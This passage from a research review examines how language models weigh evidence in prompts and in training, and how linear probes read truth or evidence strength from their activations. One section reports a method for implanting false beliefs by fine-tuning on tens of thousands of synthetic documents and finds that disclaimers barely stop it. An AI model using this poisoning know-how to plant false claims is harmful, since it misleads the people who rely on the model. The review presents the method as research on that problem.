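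All the records followed a fixed format, so no author's tone could influence the forecasts, but the wording of the gene-knockout records still could. They included glosses such as "almost certainly not a dependency", which a model could have followed instead of the number beside it. The drug records offer a better test, because the word "upregulates" appeared next to every increase, even one with an adjusted P value of .90. On average, the models changed their forecasts little after inconclusive results, which suggests that they used the statistics. But the average combines results that pointed toward the hypothesis with results that pointed away from it, so mistakes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

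The data come from public sources, so the models could draw on prior knowledge. Igoe and colleagues measured this knowledge using each model's forecast before it received any evidence. In those forecasts, the Ibis0 classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 on genetic associations. The weights exclude prior knowledge because they compare each forecast with the model's previous one.

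The experiment covers only part of what makes evidence strong. Results differed in size, statistical significance and relevance, but no record described a missing control group or patients lost to follow-up. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same method could measure how models respond to methodological notes and conflicts of interest.

### Relevant results and relevant-sounding text

Some results deserve more weight because they bear more directly on the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues had biologists rank the types of evidence. For a claim about a drug, the biologists put the same drug in another cell line first, followed by a drug with the same mechanism, a different drug in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's overall effects, and unrelated results.

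The models followed the experts' ranking only loosely. The closest match came from the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, with correlations between relevance and weight of 0.18 to 0.37 across the three fields. Agreement was strongest for gene knockouts. For drugs, all the models gave less weight to results from drugs with the same mechanism than the experts' ranking warranted, and Claude Opus 5 gave disproportionate weight to overall summaries.

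The models may have been right about the mechanisms. In the belumosudil example, the prompt labelled the malaria drug artesunate as having the same mechanism because a broad category listed both drugs as inhibitors, though their more specific entries had nothing in common. In its written reasoning, the trained model questioned the label and set the result aside. The labels also weaken the test. Each record was labelled with its relation to the hypothesis, so a model could rank relevance from the label without understanding the biology.

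*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) shows what can happen when relevance is only a matter of wording. The researchers collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which side its answer took. They tested each passage against at least five opposing ones, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, which is how often the model's answer took its side. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all several generations old.

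Claude Instant then edited the passages. Some edits changed a passage's style, for example by making it more objective or technical, or by adding information or scientific references. Others increased its relevance by making it match the question more closely. As a control, Wan and colleagues added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits had little effect or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. Even adding an opening sentence to state that the text was about the question raised the win rate, although that sentence contained no evidence for either answer.

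These results count against a simple wording hypothesis, under which a more authoritative style should have won more often. They do not support the evidence hypothesis either, because added information and references did not help. However, the references are a weak test of the evidence hypothesis, since a model added them and they may not have pointed to real studies. A close match with the question is better described as another correlate of useful evidence, because an author can add it without doing any research.

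Wan and colleagues did not hold wording constant, and several edits rewrote the whole passage, so style and content sometimes changed together. They told the models to use only the supplied text, but this instruction cannot guarantee that prior knowledge had no effect on the answers. The choice of confidence measure also mattered. When they asked models to rate how convincing a single passage was, the ratings had little relation to the passage's win rate.

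### Reliable and unreliable sources

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied reliability instead of relevance. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science exam questions, each with a text that contained the correct answer. A stronger and a weaker version of the text differed in one of four ways:

| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | A reputable authority | An anonymous post or an individual |
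| Specificity | Detailed evidence | General remarks |
| Recency | Recent findings | Older findings |
| Method | A controlled experiment | Something a witness saw |

Stronger evidence significantly raised the confidence that models stated as a percentage (P = .015) and their sampled confidence, the consistency of repeated answers (P = .038), but token probability did not rise. A researcher who used only token probability would therefore conclude that the strength of the evidence made no difference to these models.

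A related test by Kim and colleagues suggests why. In some texts, the correct answer came from a guess or a vague memory rather than a sound explanation. The table gives GPT-4o's average confidence.

| Text supplied | Stated | Token probability | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Sound explanation | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guess or vague memory | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Token probability was slightly higher after a guess than after a sound explanation. Both texts contained the answer, which made its words easy to predict, and the reason given for the answer hardly affected the probability. Stated confidence, however, fell after a guess. The model's choice of answer therefore doesn't always reflect its assessment of how well the text supports that answer, and token probability mainly measures the choice. Sampled confidence is harder to interpret because it rose with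 stronger evidence in the main test but barely differed between an explanation and a guess.

Higher stated confidence was not always justified. Credible sources and detailed evidence raised it while accuracy fell. Recent findings and controlled experiments raised both.

Kim and colleagues did not hold wording constant. Language models wrote the texts, and the tested models could judge a source's reliability only from its description, so they may have responded to phrases such as "controlled experiment" in the way they respond to a booster. The tested models also had substantial prior knowledge. Without any text, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 67% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 73%, and both were already confident, so evidence could not raise their confidence much.

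### A forecaster's track record

A source's record of past accuracy is better evidence of its reliability than a description of the source. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of two people's weekly river forecasts. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various claims were to be true. The claims were worded identically whichever forecaster endorsed them, and the forecasters lived in an invented village, so no model could know anything about them beforehand. The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when the more accurate forecaster endorsed it than when the other did.

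| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes of events | Spiritual causes of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

If high and low water are equally likely beforehand, a river forecast from someone who is right 90% of the time deserves a probability of 0.9, and one from someone who is right half the time deserves 0.5. The two probabilities should therefore differ by 40 percentage points, or about 36 after allowing for luck in a record of only 20 weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B came close to this difference. GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B gave the record about half the weight it deserved, whereas Igoe and colleagues found overreaction.

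No such calculation exists for the other claims, which explained local events. In one pair, one claim was that goat pens had caused a summer fever, and the other was that spirits from a burial ground had. Skill at predicting water levels may be some evidence of a person's knowledge of the natural world but little evidence of their knowledge of spirits, so the drop in the last column could be reasonable.

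It could also reflect low starting beliefs, since spiritual claims that nobody endorsed scored only 0 to 7. Near zero, even strong evidence changes a score by only a few points. Guan therefore repeated the comparison in log-odds, and natural causes still gained more in all six models. In another version, the models played a villager in a world where spirits exist, which raised the starting scores for spiritual claims to between 26 and 63. Four of the five models that had applied the record to natural causes still favoured natural causes over spiritual ones, but the difference disappeared for Qwen3.5-27B.

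The forecaster's account of their method also affected the models' judgments. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, all six models gave that forecaster's endorsement of natural causes about 5 to 18 points less weight, even though the log was the same. A careful reader might do the same, because a good record with an implausible explanation could be luck, but the models had no evidence that either method worked.

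Guan's other experiments show that vocabulary can change models' judgements even when there is no evidence. Models rated the credibility of vague New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format, they rated the statements higher when the spiritual leader was the source, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the scientist. Guan then rewrote the statements with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left them just as meaningless, and the models favoured the physicist in 10 of the 12 combinations. There were only two statements of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

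The word an expert used to admit ignorance also affected the models' answers. When models answered as particular survey participants, their confidence in a scientific belief fell by 0.61 to 1.24 points on a seven-point scale after an expert called its mechanism "unknown", and by 1.01 to 1.58 points after an expert called it "a mystery". Both answers admit the same lack of knowledge, so the difference comes from the word and its associations. Confidence in religious beliefs barely changed after the answer "a mystery".

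### Strong evidence for implausible treatments

The models Guan tested mostly still doubted spirits when a reliable person endorsed them. Models were much less sceptical of implausible claims that came with a clinical trial. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions comparing medical treatments and the reports of the randomised trials that answered them. They left the text of the reports unchanged except for the name of the treatment, which they replaced throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

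Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, were asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, and could also answer "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they largely gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment, whatever had replaced it. Telling the models to be sceptical made "uncertain" answers more common, but even then each model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, for altered treatments than for real ones. Telling them to act as an experienced clinician made no difference.

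Some models noticed the problem in their written reasoning. One questioned an article in which cocaine was part of an HIV treatment. Another tried to make sense of a SIM card as a "flat, possibly absorbable" material. A third made no comment and calculated the difference between a trial's "ladder arm" and its standard arm.

These answers are mistaken if the models were judging whether the treatments work. Suppose a trial result is 20 times more likely if a treatment works than if it does not. The result raises the probability that the treatment works to 0.95 if that probability was 0.5 before the trial, but to only 0.002 if it was 0.0001. A sensible reader would also give less weight to a report about a therapeutic ladder, suspecting that it was fabricated or garbled.

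However, many of the questions began with "Given these studies", so a model that summarised the reports accurately was doing what it was asked. The models in Guan's study instead rated whether a claim was true, which may explain why their prior beliefs had more influence. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious boundary between following a text and questioning it.

The experiment controls wording unusually well, because only the treatment's name changed. The nonsense words also removed most prior knowledge of the treatment, though a model might still have recognised a well-known trial from its numbers. But Mo and colleagues changed the plausibility of the claim, not the quality of the trials. They also excluded questions whose original evidence was insufficient, so the results do not show whether models become less certain when trials are weak. Researchers could test this by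 pairing each nonsense treatment with both a large randomised trial and a small uncontrolled study, especially if they asked models separately what the study reported and how likely the treatment was to work.

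## Experiments on what models absorb in training

How a model responds to a hedge or a trial description in its prompt depends on what it learned in training. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on selected text. Most of the experiments below use fine-tuning, because pretraining a large model is expensive and researchers can rarely control the text used for it.

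### What next-word prediction rewards

During pretraining, the training algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is one bit for a token with a probability of 0.5 and more than four bits for a token with a probability of 0.05.

Under this penalty, a model scores better if it learns when authors hedge. Suppose that after describing a small study with no comparison group, 70% of the time authors write that a treatment "may reduce" symptoms, and 30% of the time they write that it "reduces" them.

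| Probability the model gives to "may reduce" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 70% | 0.88 bits |
| 95% | 1.35 bits |

The best prediction matches what authors actually do. A model that almost always predicted a hedge, as a careful statistician might want, would do worse than one that guessed.

To reach 0.88 bits, the model has to distinguish small uncontrolled studies from large trials, so prediction rewards some sensitivity to evidence, though the reward may be slight. In the earlier example, a hedge carried 0.03 bits of information about a study's strength. Shared information is the same in both directions, so knowing the study's strength would save only 0.03 bits in predicting the hedge. Field, language and journal also predict hedging, and a model can learn from those instead. If abstracts state results more firmly than discussions do, a model trained mostly on abstracts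 would learn the firmer style.

### When prediction rewards being right

A model can learn how authors write without learning which of them are right, because it is trained to predict unreliable papers as well as reliable ones. Accuracy helps it when it predicts other documents. Suppose a large trial reports that a drug prevents deaths and a blog post denies it. If the trial is right, later guidelines, textbooks and trial reports will mostly agree with it, and a model that has absorbed the trial's claim will predict them better. Over many such cases, absorbing more from trials than from blogs would reduce the model's total prediction error.

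However, this rewards agreement with other documents, which may be wrong. The medical practices that Tayebi Arasteh collected were standard before they were reversed, so a model that absorbed them would have predicted the textbooks of the time well.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training a model to predict text leads it to favour correct statements when wrong ones are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one version the errors were random, and in another every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error the generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in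 its training text would score 50%.

The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. When the two solutions were equally long, the second figure rose to 49.3%, so the model essentially favoured neither. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and rule-based errors. The model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

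The choice of measure affected the results. Comparing the correct solution with only one of its possible errors made the 86-million-parameter model look right 87.4% of the time. That figure can overstate the model's preference for the truth, because a random error can take many forms. These forms share the probability, so each one is unlikely even if the model has no such preference.

Careless mistakes in different laboratories may be random, but spin and the failure to publish unfavourable results bias many papers in the same direction. If the analogy with the false rules holds, learning to predict text would do little to filter out these shared errors. The analogy is loose, because Krestnikov's models were small and a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. Krestnikov also found that the models partly filtered out one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication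 and left the rest of the solution correct.

### Random tags as markers of reliability

A model might learn to absorb more from reliable sources if they help it predict other documents. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is possible. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases.

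In the first stage, some training texts were definitions, each linking an alias such as "xyz" to a name such as Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might say that "abc" was Socrates, while an answer said that abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

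The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases and new people, so nothing rewarded the model for using either tag. All the definitions were correct, including those with the unreliable tag. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with new random strings. Because the tags meant nothing before the experiment, the model must have learned to treat them differently in the first stage.

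The effect grew as the tag became a more reliable indicator of accuracy, and it disappeared when the tag was uninformative. When the tag was right 95% of the time, it could outweigh direct evidence. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A scientific parallel would be a model that absorbs a weak study from a respected journal more readily than a strong study from an obscure one.

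Some second-stage definitions carried a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unseen tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the anomaly, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment's evidence that the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable sources is therefore stronger than its evidence that the model absorbs more from reliable sources than from unfamiliar ones.

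The mechanism is also uncertain. Each training text pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a definition and its matching questions push the parameters in more similar directions when the definition has the reliable tag, even if the model has not yet been trained on that definition. Learning a reliably tagged definition would then also improve the answers to related questions. The researchers found less support for the idea that the model looks up a definition's tag when it answers. With the standard word order, a linear probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations.

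An earlier experiment used named sources instead of random strings. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports fine-tuning models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The training data also included descriptions with no source attached. When 75%, 90% or 100% of these agreed with TechNews, the models learned to give TechNews's answer.

### Formal and informal styles

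Both experiments taught models which source to follow. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, instead looked for preferences that models already had from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces and two employers. For each person, five biographies in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second. After fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on all the biographies, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference between the styles.

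| Comparison | Preference for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it did not come from a match in style between the test and training text. The preference ranged from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers. In a set of Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

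Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer formal text because it agreed more often with the rest of their pretraining data. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspapers' version or the novels'. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both versions equally, and it reversed when nine in ten backed the novels. They also created a preference between two groups of invented newspapers by having the neutral biographies agree more often with one group.

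These results show that agreement with other text can create and remove preferences during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, so the original preference may have arisen differently. Formal biographies may be easier to learn from. The newspaper example opens with the date and place of birth, while the novel begins "Once upon a time". Models also learned facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports even when no other text contradicted them.

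The experiment also compared styles rather than degrees of certainty. An abstract that says a drug "may reduce" deaths is as formal as one that says it "reduces" them, so a preference for formality would lead a model to favour science over gossip but would not help it choose between two papers.

### Credible sources and disclaimers

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested credibility in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each false claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Two were that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane and that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After fine-tuning Llama on the documents, the researchers measured "belief", meaning how far it answered as if the claim were true.

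Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents in four ways. The first version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, the second attributed them to believable fictional ones, and the third removed all names and signs of credibility. Belief was about the same in all three. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some measures. The largest drop came when the model had to choose between detailed technical accounts of the true and false claims. Slocum and colleagues caution that this rewrite also made many documents more generic, so the loss of detail could explain the drop.

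Disclaimers had little effect. One version put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed the false statements. The warnings reduced belief in absurd claims, such as the one about gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could understand the warning and still absorb the claim, since it easily recognised that the documents were false when asked about them directly. By contrast, when the researchers trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a claim was true, it did not go on treating the claim as true without the instruction.

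Other features of the documents mattered more. Starting from low-quality documents, the researchers improved one feature at a time. The model's belief in the claim rose substantially when the documents agreed with one another or stated the claim directly, but much less when they were more realistic. More varied documents also led the model to apply the claim to indirectly related questions.

The model's prior knowledge partly limited which false claims it absorbed. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted how well training would implant it, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. This limit would be weakest for the errors that matter most in science, because a mistaken finding usually has to be plausible to get published.

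### Why sources mattered in some experiments

Source and style affected what models absorbed in the experiments by Krasheninnikov, Li and their colleagues, but names and institutions made no difference in *Believe It or Not*. Differences in experimental design could explain this apparent conflict.

Li and colleagues gave one model two versions of each fact, so it had to favour one of them. Slocum and colleagues trained a separate model on each version of the documents, and all of each model's documents supported the same claim. A document's source may help to settle a disagreement but matter little when every new document agrees. Schuster and colleagues found that in prompts, too, repetition could outweigh a source's credibility.

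The cues also differed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags that perfectly predicted accuracy and gave the model thousands of examples. A famous university's name is a weaker cue because it appears in pretraining data beside sound research, retractions and jokes. A third possibility is that 40,000 documents implanted most claims so thoroughly that credible names could add little. In a related test, Slocum and colleagues describe scores on their open-ended questions as near the maximum.

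An experiment could test the first explanation by training one model on two conflicting claims, one attributed to respected institutions and the other to anonymous authors, with the same number of documents for each. If the model favoured the institutions' claim, credibility would matter only when sources disagree. If it had no preference, the tags and writing styles in the earlier experiments would look like special cases.

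None of these experiments varied study quality. The closest equivalent for study quality would train a model on invented papers with the same wording and kind of source. Half would describe randomised trials, and half small uncontrolled studies that reached the opposite conclusion. If the model absorbed more from the trials, it would be applying a rule about study design that it had learned in pretraining.

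### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments show what a model can learn from a few thousand tidy examples, but in pretraining, cues to reliability are noisy, and the documents that confirm or refute a claim may be far apart. The tag effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition, and it weakened as the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment) increased. Pretraining uses much larger batches, although each one is a tiny share of the data, so the implication for pretraining is unclear. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size, so it may be stronger in today's leading models, which are far larger.

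Some researchers have added source labels to pretraining documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned faster when each document began with its web address. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels worked mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so a model could benefit without knowing a site's reputation. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality or its topic and format made no noticeable difference.

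Models therefore do seem to predict text better when they are told its source. The quality score rated how educational a page was, not whether its claims were true, and a model may be able to judge educational value from the text alone, so these results don't show that quality is irrelevant. These studies measured general performance and did not test which of two conflicting claims a model absorbed. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels can also do harm, since models trained with them were worse at inferring hidden features of a text from a short prompt.

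### Retracted findings

Retracted papers offer a natural test of whether models absorb corrections, because journals have publicly withdrawn them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers used for training, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. It found about 12,229 of them, nearly one in three. In a separate sample, 53% of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, though some of those citations may have been critical.

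A retracted claim can still be true, because papers are sometimes retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication, which don't make a finding wrong. Among the matches, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention on social media. All were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each article and asked whether the journal had retracted it. GPT-OSS 120B classified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

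The models had learned something about retractions. All three identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent answers would have overlapped on about 0.5 articles. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about other articles. But when they correctly identified a retraction, their detailed explanations were usually wrong. The prompt's instruction to answer from the title and abstract may have lowered the scores, since many replies were only that the text did not mention a retraction. Asking about the article's history might have drawn out more knowledge, and a model with web search could look up the notice.

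Language models are trained to predict text, which may explain why retractions have little effect on what they learn. A famous paper's claim can appear in the paper, in press coverage and in hundreds of citing articles, while the retraction may appear in a short notice and a few news stories. Judging by the disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues tested, even a warning attached to the claim may not stop a model from absorbing it.

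Removing a claim after training is difficult too. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. They wrote two sets of questions about these claims. They then trained two models to stop giving the original answers to the first set while keeping their answers to questions on other findings. The table shows how often each model's answer exactly matched the paper's.

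| Model | First set, before | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 87.9% | 44.6% | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.6% | 67.9% | 76.2% | 75.4% |

The training suppressed answers to the questions it used but left most answers to the other set intact, so it did not remove the underlying claims. A second method reduced Llama's matches to 33.1% on the first set and 12.8% on the second. It also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.8% to 51.1%.

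The high starting scores overstate how much the models had memorised. Paul and colleagues used OLMo itself to check the questions and discarded claims when too few types of question passed. Some questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so a model could guess the answers. The papers were also retracted after 2024, so the training data may have contained the claims without the retraction notices.

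## Reading evidence strength from a model's internal states

A model may have learned information about evidence that does not show in its answers. With an open model, researchers can record the numbers it computes while processing a claim and look for that information in them, usually with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. The list has about a thousand numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. To build a probe for evidence strength, a researcher collects claims with known grades, runs each one through the model, and saves the vector for the claim's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole claim. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to predict the grades from the saved vectors, leaving the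 model itself unchanged.

With two classes, strong and weak, the classifier is usually a logistic regression:

p(strong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of each entry of h times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that strong claims get high probabilities and weak claims get low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a claim's score depends on how far its activation vector lies in that direction. The researcher then tests the probe on claims not used to fit it.

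A good score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label. That information may not be evidence strength, and the model may not use it when it answers questions.

### A probe that detects only the source

Suppose a researcher has 100 strong claims from a guideline website, all worded "X is an effective intervention for Y", and 100 weak claims from a database of small trials, all worded "X improved Y compared with placebo". Predicting the next word requires information about recent words, so a model's activations will differ between the two templates. A probe could separate the strong claims from the weak ones perfectly by detecting the word "intervention".

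Testing the probe on new claims would not expose the confound if those claims came from the same two sources. Training another probe on randomly shuffled labels, a common check, would not expose it either. The second probe would score about 50, which would rule out luck as the explanation for the first probe's score but would not rule out the confound.

A lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only the words, would be more revealing. It would also score 100, so the researcher would have no reason to think the model tracks anything deeper than wording. The researcher could also test the probe on a third source with its own style. If the guideline website later published a claim with weak evidence, such as "Magnets are an effective intervention for arthritis", the probe would classify its evidence as strong.

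### Control tasks

Probes can also score well by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

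| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with fewer free parameters | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probes on real tags, but it learned the random tags almost as well, so its accuracy gives little information about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they memorised a great deal too.

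Selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. High selectivity also does not rule out a confound, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. In the example of the two sources, a probe that detects only a template would look highly selective, because it would score 100 on new claims when trained on the real labels and 50 when trained on a random label for each claim.

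Shuffling labels within groups can control for a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions led to success more often than others, so a probe could have done well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke any other link between activations and success. All 50 main probes beat the controls trained on these shuffled labels, by an average of 28 AUROC points for one model and 26 for the other. A similar control for evidence strength would shuffle grades within each source. A probe that detected only the source would then do no better than its control.

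### Truth probes and changes of style

Much of the research on probes concerns truth rather than evidence. Researchers train a probe on simple true and false statements, then check whether it still works when the style changes.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements without changing their content. They added typos, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. On the original statements in one dataset, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 96. Scores fell across ten models as the text became less like ordinary writing. Translation lowered scores especially sharply, even though the translated text was no harder for the models to predict.

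Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test data cannot fully explain the drop. Truth had become harder to recover from the activations themselves. Scientific abstracts rarely contain heavy typos, so for abstracts this result matters less than the effect of word order and translation.

Other tests have had mixed results. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly on chat-formatted text. But in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain text still reached AUROCs of 92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 99 for Qwen 3 8B when applied to chat. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or". *When Truthful Representations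 Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that an ordinary linear probe was less stable on such sentences for Gemma 2 9B, and that a probe designed to handle negation gave a cleaner signal.

A probe that works across formats could still be measuring something other than truth. *When Role-playing* acknowledges that its probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that were neither true nor false. Probes trained with only two classes often labelled them true or false with high confidence. This is a serious limitation for science, where many claims are unsettled.

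The training data can encourage such shortcuts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the words alone are enough to predict the label in many public safety datasets. They built new datasets from minimal pairs, which share every word except those that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement says that a man served in the United States Army, and the false one says that he served in the United States Marine Corps. With up to a million labels, probes still separated true statements from false ones, so some truth probes detect more than style.

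### The clinical claims

Tayebi Arasteh applied the method to evidence strength. He ran 20,611 short clinical claims from four sources through 22 open models and fitted probes to predict which of four evidence grades each claim had. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included medical models and models trained to reason.

| Source | Graded claims | Typical claim | Basis of the grade |
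|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones | Predicted risk of bias, relative to other trials |
| Medical reversals | 395 | Locked boxes for pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning | How strong the evidence seemed before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force (US) | 224 | A school asthma programme is effective | Strength of the panel's finding |
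| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Screening for syphilis in pregnancy | The panel's letter grade |

He trained the probes on 14,425 claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer for each model, and tested the probes on the remaining 3,093. The main score averages four AUROCs, each measuring how well the probe separates one grade from the other three. Where each model has its own score, the table shows the median.

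| Classifier or test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 71.8 |
| Probe trained on shuffled grades | 44.8 |
| Lexical baseline | 78.9 |
| Length, hedge density and word frequency | About 61 |
| Probe, within one source | 59.9 |
| Probe, on new topics | 58.0 |
| Probe, on a new grading system | 52.0 |

The probes clearly beat those trained on shuffled grades, scoring between 69.5 and 75.7 across all 22 models. As in the example of the two sources, this comparison rules out luck, and the other rows show what the probes detected.

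### Words other than hedges

The lexical baseline used counts of words and short strings of characters, giving more weight to rarer ones. It scored 78.9, higher than the probe for any model. Tayebi Arasteh also gave a classifier both the activations and the lexical baseline's prediction. For all 22 models, this classifier scored lower than the lexical baseline alone, by 5.6 points on average.

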